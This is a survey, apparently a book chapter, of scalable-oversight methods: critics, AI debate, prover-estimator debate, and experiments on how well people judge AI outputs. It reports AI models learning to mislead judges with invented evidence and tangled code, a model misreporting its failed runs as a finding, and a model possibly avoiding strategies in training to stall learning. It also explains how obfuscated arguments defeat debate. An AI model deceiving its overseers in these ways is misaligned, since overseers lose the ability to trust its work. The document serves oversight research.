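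Producing an answer can be easier than checking one when a question has many correct answers. If a question has exactly one correct answer, producing it is at least as hard as checking a proposed one, because anyone who can produce the answer can check a proposal by comparing the two. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because any one of them will do. Checking may not get easier, because the checker has to judge whatever answer is proposed, including borderline cases.

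One reader of Wentworth's post replied that an overseer can reject an output that is hard to check and ask for one that is easier to check. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches. Checking it takes precise instruments, but they can ask for a taller pile, and a twelve-inch one is easy to make. Similarly, an overseer who receives a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops if it finds one can ask for a program that obviously stops.

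An overseer can also ask for evidence along with the answer. Another reader gave the example of numbers that are the product of two primes, which are easy to make but hard to recognise unless whoever made the number also supplies the primes. An overseer can often make a hard-to-check task easy to check by requiring such evidence, but will then reject some good outputs that come without it.

Wentworth answered that this works for outputs that look doubtful, but an adversary would look for outputs that seem fine to the overseer and aren't. He thinks reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing one carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The first reader replied that under that penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires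 only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. A meaningful chance of catching each bad output may be enough to train a model over thousands of outputs, but it gives little protection if a single bad output could do irreversible harm.

Wentworth thinks this disagreement explains most of the difference between his expectations about AI and Paul Christiano's. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he describes looking round his house at his keyboard, water bottle and refrigerator. He believes most of these things could have been better at little extra cost, in ways he didn't know to look for when he bought them. He adds in the discussion that most real problems are outside NP. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator would serve his long-term values best, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to spot a false assumption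 about them.

Someone objected that the refrigerator question isn't a problem in the sense of complexity theory, since nobody has stated it exactly. The objection is fair, but the practical difficulty remains. An overseer can use search only if they would recognise what they are looking for, and for many fuzzy tasks they might not.

Some direct evidence supports the slogan for crisp tasks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. Human annotators decided which steps were correct. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so each model must have rejected more bad steps than good ones. This is a modest but real achievement, given that each model was looking for its own mistakes.

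For oversight, whether people can check the work matters more than whether checking it is easier than doing it. Finding every subtle bug in a large code base may be easier than writing the code but still too hard for any person.

### From a critic to a debate

The reader who proposed the taller pile of sand also had an answer to the adversary who hides a flaw. Checking a whole program is very hard because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to watch all of it. But confirming a flaw is usually easy once someone has pointed it out and explained it. Leike makes the same argument for using one language model to criticise another's code. A person who would never have found a bug can often tell whether a bug the critic reports is real.

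Wentworth objected that if people can't recognise a flaw even when shown it, they would also struggle to notice examples of such flaws, so not having seen any is weak evidence against them. The reader suggested looking at cases where a claim can be tested directly. For example, someone who claims that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody can follow the explanation. The reader had also looked at some entries to a contest for harmful programs that seem innocent, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once somebody pointed it out.

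A critic widens the range a good deal, but it has two weaknesses. When it reports nothing, the overseer doesn't know whether the work is sound or the critic is incapable or unwilling. It can also report flaws that are not real, and a person may be unable to tell. Irving and colleagues observe that a flaw can itself have a flaw, which somebody else would need to point out, and so on. They propose to let this run its course as a game between two AIs, which they call debate:

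1. Both AIs see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and both train to win.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice is not allowed to switch to Hawaii halfway through, because she should have opened with her best answer. She has a reason to do so because she knows Bob will look for anything better than her first suggestion.

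The debates provide a signal for training the model, and afterwards people can simply ask it for its answer. A single debate proves little. As Barnes explained to Filan, a judge who sees one side win has reason to believe its answer only if the other side was capable and would have raised any good objection. People don't need to judge every debate, since a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts.

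Debate depends on the assumption, stated by Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Political debates give little reason to believe this. Barnes told Filan that people have never tried very hard to design debates that favour the truth, and that AI allows rules that would be impossible for human debaters. Organisers could also ban kinds of rhetoric that tend to mislead, or have monitors watch for suspicious tactics. She was not confident that these measures would be enough. But if people don't favour the truth even slightly when two equally able debaters argue over it, she saw little hope for overseeing AI by other means. Experiments with real judges are needed to find out whether people do favour it.

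### What a debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much a debate could add if both sides played perfectly. In the table, *q* is the question, H(*q*, …) is the judge's verdict after seeing the statements, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What AI contributes | When the answer is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(*q*) | P |
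| An answer, *x* | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| An answer and an objection, *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of statements in turn | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

In the third row, Bob is the only critic, and the answer is yes if Alice can say something that holds up against every objection he could raise. Each further statement in the debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition, and a debate whose length can grow polynomially with the size of the question covers all of PSPACE.

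PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, because a computer can try every possible piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same memory. It also includes questions that seem much harder, such as which side wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both play perfectly. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, perfect debaters will produce the right answer when judged by a suitable judge who works in polynomial time.

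Counting primes shows how this can work. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She also has to state how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. These two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this for about twenty rounds, until a single number is left. The judge tests whether that number is prime. With some additions and this one test, the judge can catch an error in a count of almost 80,000 primes.

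Alice and Bob can debate the tree of 81 small questions from the discussion of decomposition in the same way. Alice answers the main question and supports her answer with answers to three sub-questions. If her main answer is wrong, either one of those three is wrong or they do not support it. Bob picks the one he disputes, Alice splits that sub-question into three, and they continue until Bob's fourth choice reaches one of the 81 small questions. The judge checks only Alice's answer to that question. If Bob would have found a wrong answer had there been one, a correct answer there is evidence for the whole tree.

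The judge's own mistakes still matter when the judge checks only one leaf. With the same 1% error rate as before, the judge would probably get at least one of the 81 leaves wrong, and a dishonest Bob who knows the judge's weaknesses will steer the debate to that leaf. Debate saves the judge work but gives each side a reason to look for questions the judge gets wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example closer to what AI does now. One AI writes a large set of changes to a program, and another reviews them:

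- The reviewer claims that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
- The coder goes through the function step by step and argues that the result is right.
- The reviewer picks one of those steps, which uses a function from an outside library, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the coder assumes.
- The coder cites the library's documentation.
- The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

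The judge can now look up which version the live system runs, and so can tell who was right without reading or understanding the changes.

The theorem about PSPACE is an analogy, as Irving and colleagues say. It assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, but no real AI could solve every problem in PSPACE. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong, and for large enough numbers he would have no feasible way to find out. Researchers hoped that real debaters would usually know where the mistake was, but experiments with people gave reason to doubt it.

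### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in every role. The debaters knew a good deal of physics and argued over tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. The judges were recruited online and knew little physics. Many of the first judges paid poor attention or reasoned badly, so the researchers began screening candidates. A judge had to answer all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

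The researchers wanted to find out how a dishonest debater could win and to change the rules until that was no longer possible. They found remedies for several tricks. In free conversation, a debater could dodge criticism or pretend it was about something else, so the researchers made the debaters set out separate claims and choose one to pursue. When each debater says the other has made a mistake, a lay judge doesn't know which accusation to follow up, but the debaters do. The rules therefore let a debater give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. An honest debater regains those points on reaching the mistake, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without ever finding a mistake.

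Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of an argument and the ice with its air bubble in another. Each part looked fine to a judge who saw only that part. The remedy, called cross-examination, is to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning turned out to be convenient. The trials used human debaters, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer instead.

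In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a trick they had no remedy for, which they called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, built so that neither side can find its mistake. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say that there is a mistake somewhere in the argument.

For example, quick tests can show that a number of several hundred digits is not prime without finding a divisor. Suppose such a test has shown Bob that a number is not prime, but Alice claims it is. She splits the possible divisors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a divisor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. He picks one to challenge, and Alice splits that range in the same way, until a single number is left. To pick a false claim every time, Bob would have to find a divisor, which can be so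 hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on the difficulty. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up at a number that Alice correctly says is not a divisor.

A debater can build such arguments on almost any subject. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks some other statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle. She then claims two things:

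1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. Alice can defend each claim in the same way, using a new statement that nobody can settle. After ten rounds she has 1,024 small claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob has any idea which.

The trick works on an expert because they may know the answer through different reasoning from the argument's. A physicist might see from the conservation of energy that a ball on a string can't speed up, but that doesn't show them which of a hundred statements about forces is mistaken. The physicist could write out their own argument for the judge, but a version that a layperson can follow may be very long, and then the dishonest debater can say that it must have a mistake somewhere too. The judge is left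 with a complicated argument that one side says is probably sound and the other says probably isn't. Any step the judge checks will look fine in the honest argument, and almost always in the dishonest one too.

One obvious response is to debate whether the argument is of this suspicious kind. This would probably work for the prime number. Bob could explain that the proof behind his test is short enough for Alice to find any mistake in it, while finding a divisor is extremely hard, so his failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. For the physics arguments, the honest debater might have only a feeling, from having solved many problems, that the approach is needlessly messy, and debate is poor at conveying that kind of knowledge.

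As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for any of the physics questions they had been studying. In the few examples they published, they saw no easy way to find the mistake without going through every step. But they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the mistakes. Barnes told Filan that the finding was not established firmly enough that other people should necessarily believe it, though she was pessimistic herself.

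If the finding holds, debate can be trusted only on a much smaller class of problems than PSPACE. With one bad leaf in the tree of 81, a Bob who has to guess will find it in one debate out of 81 on average, and the judge will side with Alice in the rest. That is rare but might still be enough to train on. With twenty levels instead of four, the tree has about 3.5 billion leaves, and Bob would hardly ever find the flaw during training. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it is small enough for guessing to turn up any flaw, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

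Amplification has the same weakness. A person might split a question into sub-questions that the AI assistant can't really answer, and nobody could tell that split from a good one without working through the whole tree of sub-questions.

### Writing out the whole argument

To stop Alice from hiding a flaw, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, requires her to write out her full argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob then has a finite text to check, and the judge looks only at the part Bob disputes. The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater can win with limited computing power and the judge still has little to do. The original theorem about debate guaranteed only that the judge would have little to do.

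Under this rule, Alice could not simply claim that a range contains no divisors. She would have to write out a division for every candidate, and for a number several hundred digits long she would never finish, but Bob's test takes few enough steps to write down. The rule allows only arguments short enough to write out, so if one contains a mistake, Bob can always find it.

This takes a lot of work. In the code-review example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate was attractive because it spared everyone that work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the full argument may be impossible to write, even for an AI that reached its conclusion quickly. Suppose an AI's reasoning takes a million steps, and the length of the version people could judge grows with the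 square of that number. That version would have a trillion steps. The debaters then have to choose a path through an argument that nobody has written down, and Alice can again hide a flaw in the parts they don't examine.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which still follows a single path through the tree. Bob only has to estimate how likely the flaw is to be in each place, whereas in ordinary debate he has to find it. Alice, the prover, answers the main question and supports her answer with a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks the claim where she thinks his probability is furthest off and says whether it is too high or too low. She splits that claim into smaller ones, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

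Alice can gain or lose points in each round if Bob's new probability differs from his previous one, and in the last round if the person's verdict differs from his estimate. She gains points if she predicted the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she predicted the wrong direction. She also starts with some points that depend on how closely Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

In the tree of 81, suppose Alice has hidden one false leaf and doesn't know where it is herself. Bob gives each of her three claims a one-in-three chance of being the false one. She has to pick one of them, and can only guess which. If she keeps picking true claims, Bob's doubt falls to one in nine at the next level, then one in 27, and one in 81 at the last. His estimates are slightly wrong each time, but she gains almost nothing from such small errors. Neither of them can find the flaw, which would let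 Alice win an ordinary debate. Under the new rules she loses, because she can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable.

The approach suits code review, where it is often easier to estimate where bugs are likely to be than to find one. If the reviewer doubts a section, the coder has to support it with tests. No single test has to be conclusive, as long as the tests together make it likely that the code works. If the program has a bug that neither side can find, the coder cannot show that the reviewer's doubts are misplaced.

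Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about this protocol. The first, called completeness, protects an honest prover. If the tree meets a condition called stability and Alice can correctly answer every claim in it, she can guarantee herself a minimum average score, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The points available grow with each round, so catching Bob late makes up for anything she lost earlier.

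The second result, called soundness, protects people from a dishonest prover. For any strategy Alice uses, some estimator can limit her average score to the minimum an honest prover is guaranteed, multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. If she answers 60% of questions correctly, she can get at most about 60% of that minimum. This holds even if her arguments are obfuscated or unstable. The estimator needs more computing power than Alice, but the amount is limited, and it doesn't have to solve problems that are intractable for her.

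Stability measures how sensitive a conclusion is to mistakes in its parts. If each part of an argument has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the argument is ρ-stable when the chance that its conclusion is wrong is at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If each of them has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is overturned is at most 4%, however many studies there are, so the argument is ρ-stable with ρ = 4.

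A chain of deductions is much more fragile, because one bad step ruins it. With 30 steps and a 1% chance of error in each, the conclusion has up to a 30% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 30. ρ can't be larger than the number of parts, because a conclusion can go wrong only if at least one part does. The condition is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how far ρ is below the number of parts. The number of debates needed before training has a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels in the tree. If ρ is as large as the number of parts, this is no better than looking for the flaw at random.

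The earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one claim is true given that certain others are. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as authors. The July 2026 version instead uses the chance that each claim is wrong on its own, and the theorem holds with this correction.

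The condition excludes correct arguments that depend delicately on every part. The standard example is a long mathematical proof. Even if Alice knows that the proof is right and can answer any question about it, Bob can defeat her by giving many steps a slightly low probability, because small doubts about the steps add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The protocol rejects her argument because it can't distinguish it from a false argument with the same structure. She can win only with a sturdier argument for the same conclusion. This errs on the side of safety, but people would lose some correct answers that both debaters know.

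Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope the loss would be small in practice. Most arguments may be either mathematical, in which case software could check them, or based on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and law, in which case they are often stable. But a lot of reasoning doesn't fit neatly into either group. For example, a plan for keeping an AI system under control might depend on six assumptions that all have to hold and that nobody can prove.

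Stability helps most when a claim has many parts and depends heavily on none of them. But the computing power Bob is allowed in the proof grows as 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of parts at each split. For three parts that factor is 512, and for ten it is about a billion. In a debate about thirty studies, the debaters would have to group the studies into small batches at several levels, and the grouping might be less stable than the plain majority.

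The soundness proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not how to build one in practice. It constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter, so ordinary training would have to produce him. The guarantees also hold only on average across many questions, so a well-trained prover could still be wrong about a particular one. And they assume that the human judge's verdict at the bottom of the tree is correct. If people share a mistaken belief, the debaters will learn to argue from it, a problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues list among those they have not solved.

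In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, Pfau says developers would need to show two things before relying on debate. The first is that honesty is the best strategy once training has settled down, which is what the theorems are about. The second is that training has reached that point. A model could prevent this by avoiding certain strategies during training, so that it is never rewarded for them and never learns to use them. Its scores would level off as though it had learnt all it could, and Pfau says researchers are still far from a method that would rule this out.

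## How well do people judge AI outputs, alone and with AI help?

The theorems about debate assume that a person will judge the last small claim correctly. Experiments with human judges give some idea of how often people do, and how much an AI assistant helps them.

### Judging alone and in a hurry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the work of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Judges could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote Python programs, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Most of the 35 judges of the reading task were teachers, writers, editors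 or students. The ten judges of the programs studied computer science or electronic engineering.

Training used automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, the stand-in was either a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments or one that had learned which chatbot replies people generally prefer. A program earned a reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

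| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training the AI barely made its outputs more correct, but judges approved them more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. On the reading task, judges were wrong over 40% of the time even before the training. Training with one of the two rewards raised their error rate above 50%, the rate expected from guessing at random between two answers.

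Judges missed faults in the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. These programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges gave up on reading them and relied on three to five tests of their own, which some faulty programs passed. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing.

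Later work casts doubt on how much of this is due to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) reports serious faults in the experiment's training code. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, so in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. Since the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

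With these faults fixed and a newer base model, training on general preferences raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. Chandna and colleagues retested only that setting and did not repeat the trial with human judges. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model was not given the passage because human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

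People with the passage in front of them approved about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound convincing. But the experiment provides little evidence about how often normal training produces such a model.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested over 420 online workers without AI help, and also tested the model GPT-5-mini. On 952 test questions, the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time, and the model's answer 68.9%. People got 83% right on one set of conversations with a possibly deceptive AI, and 12.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. Many of these questions asked people to produce an answer, so the figures may understate how well they would recognise a good one.

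Experts judging work in their own field do much better, though it takes them a lot of effort. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its employees' jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand as it would grade a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met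 the standard either.

### When people lean on the help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports a trial in which an AI assistant seems to have made judges worse at noticing an AI's mistakes.

The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and others tested facts or reasoning. People answered alone or with one of two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and with no indication of which it rated most likely. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, completed those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The researchers treated the most common answer among three people as their joint verdict.

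Joint verdicts were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. The help appears to have made almost no difference to overall accuracy, but it changed which questions people got right. Out of 1,000 of these questions, Sonnet alone gets 653 right and 347 wrong. Without help, people correctly answer 127 of those 347 (36.7%), but with Sonnet's suggestions they correctly answer only 71 (20.6%). They make up most of this loss on the questions Sonnet gets right, where their number of correct answers rises from 498 to 546.

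For oversight, those 56 lost corrections matter more than the total, because the person is there to catch what the model gets wrong. They also matter for training, since raters who come to share the model's mistakes will reward them. People also judged detailed unsafe plans less accurately with AI help. They judged 89.7% of these plans correctly when working alone, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

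Offering several answers did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% of the time on questions about emotional conversations. They could not see how Sonnet ranked the answers, so they were probably responding to how plausible its top answer sounded. Splitting questions into subtasks was meant to leave people the parts where Gemini had low confidence, but in one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and most people could only review its answers.

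The researchers treat these figures as comparisons between groups and do not claim that the help caused the whole difference. They also counted the model's mistakes from separate runs, so a person who got help did not necessarily see the same mistake. On two sets of factual questions, the model could search the web in those runs but not when it was helping people. Results also varied widely around the averages. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions.

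Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem a few months earlier. They offered help only on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17 points where the model was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the 5-point rise could have been chance. People did not get worse at correcting the model in this trial. That may be because they saw its suggestions only on questions where its confidence was low, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be certain.

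Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into subtasks. This helped with long stories and looking up facts, but did not change how well people detected deception. The model had based the subtasks on the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and none involved checking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 42 points. Each of these groups contained few questions.

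People and models make different mistakes, so combining their judgments could improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations. In the larger trial, someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the human verdict would have been right 78% of the time, but nobody has found a reliable way to choose. The researchers tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

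### Knowing the answer already

Earlier results looked more encouraging. In the first sandwiching experiments, which Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022, people who could chat with an unreliable model answered more questions correctly than the model alone or people without it. The participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, as an overseer should.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the data and suggests a less impressive explanation. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

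That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without any oversight of the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model gets 75% right whether or not the person knows the answer. By answering what they know and copying the model's answers to the rest, the person scores 40% + 60% × 75% = 85%, even though they caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions they couldn't answer themselves. With a model that gets 95% right, the same strategy scores 97%, so the person adds two points, and that contribution keeps shrinking as the model improves.

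Recchia and colleagues then ran their own trials on questions that most participants were unlikely to know. They truthfully told participants that the model was usually right, but not always. In the first trial, 192 people discussed the questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In the second trial, people checked the model's answers by searching online, and some also had a research plan written by the model. People with and without the plan became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

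Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, fits this pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

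How well people use an AI assistant's help seems to depend a great deal on what it shows them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* cites a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2026), in which people relied on the AI more sensibly when it gave them search results and evidence but not its own verdict. The paper also suggests asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice. Both ideas still need testing on wrong answers that are stated confidently.

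### One adviser or two

Debate deals with deference in another way, by giving the judge a reason to doubt each side. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assign that answer, and it is wrong half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with human judges. Its experiments involved 507 people and covered ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. On supersonic passenger flight, for example, a judge might start out believing that supersonic aircraft had never existed, and then have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market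 or only funded early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, in three turns each of at most 100 words.

Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single adviser left accuracy about the same (51.3% to 48.8%). When several people judged the same debate and the researchers combined their verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real gains for people who began with mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people had learned anything about the wider subject.

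*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar trial on claims about COVID-19, in which debate improved accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. The advantage of debate was about three times as large for people with mainstream views as for sceptics, who had the most to correct.

Advisers and debaters also affect judges differently as they become more capable. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested models of different strengths in both roles. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the results, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, including when the advisers were wrong, so accuracy fell. In debates, however, judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, as Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments, explains in the talk *Empirical Progress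 on Debate*. This is some of the best evidence for Irving and colleagues' assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

However, consultancy may be too weak a baseline for debate. If an adviser is wrong half the time by design, anyone who trusts it will do badly. Real models choose which answer to defend, and they are usually right. Someone who always agrees with a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, while providing no oversight. Recchia and colleagues found that it was hard to reliably improve on an adviser that chose its own side. So whether debate helps depends partly on whether it is compared with a bad adviser, a good one or none.

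Three other trials help to separate these cases. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) report the first in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, and only they could see the story in question. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with weaker models and tried many kinds of task. Carro and colleagues and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) both summarise this earlier work.

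| Trial | Task | Judge and help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Factual and reading questions | People chatting with a model | Better than people or model alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Questions about a story | People reading short debates | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Story hidden from the judge | People, with human debaters | Debate beat one adviser |
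| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Story hidden from the judge | People or weaker models, with AI debaters | Debate beat one adviser |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Many kinds | Weaker models, with AI debaters | Debate beat one adviser, but did not consistently beat no help unless the judge lacked a text |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Hard questions | People reading arguments for both answers, then chatting | No overall gain, but better where the model was wrong |
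| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 claims | People, with AI debaters | Up 6.9%; down 1.3% with one adviser |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Questions the model was unsure about | People shown two suggested answers | 28.4% to 38.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Unfamiliar science and technology | People, with AI debaters | 41.3% to 57.6% |
| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | Safety-related questions | People shown up to three suggested answers | 62.5% to 61.7%; model's mistakes corrected, 36.7% to 20.6% |

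### Missing facts and missing skill

Debate has succeeded most clearly in trials where the debaters could read a story and the judge could not. If one debater misrepresents the story, the other can quote the sentence that proves them wrong, and the judge only has to read the quotation. A single adviser can leave that sentence out. In Michael and colleagues' trial, many of the judges' mistakes with a single human adviser happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

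The trials with hidden stories may be better evidence about judging a large code base than about judging a question in theoretical physics. An overseer who has no time to read the code is in much the same position as a judge who isn't allowed to see the story, and a critic can point the overseer to the right line. But a judge who can see a whole proof and can't follow it lacks a skill, which quotations can't supply. Kenton and colleagues found mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

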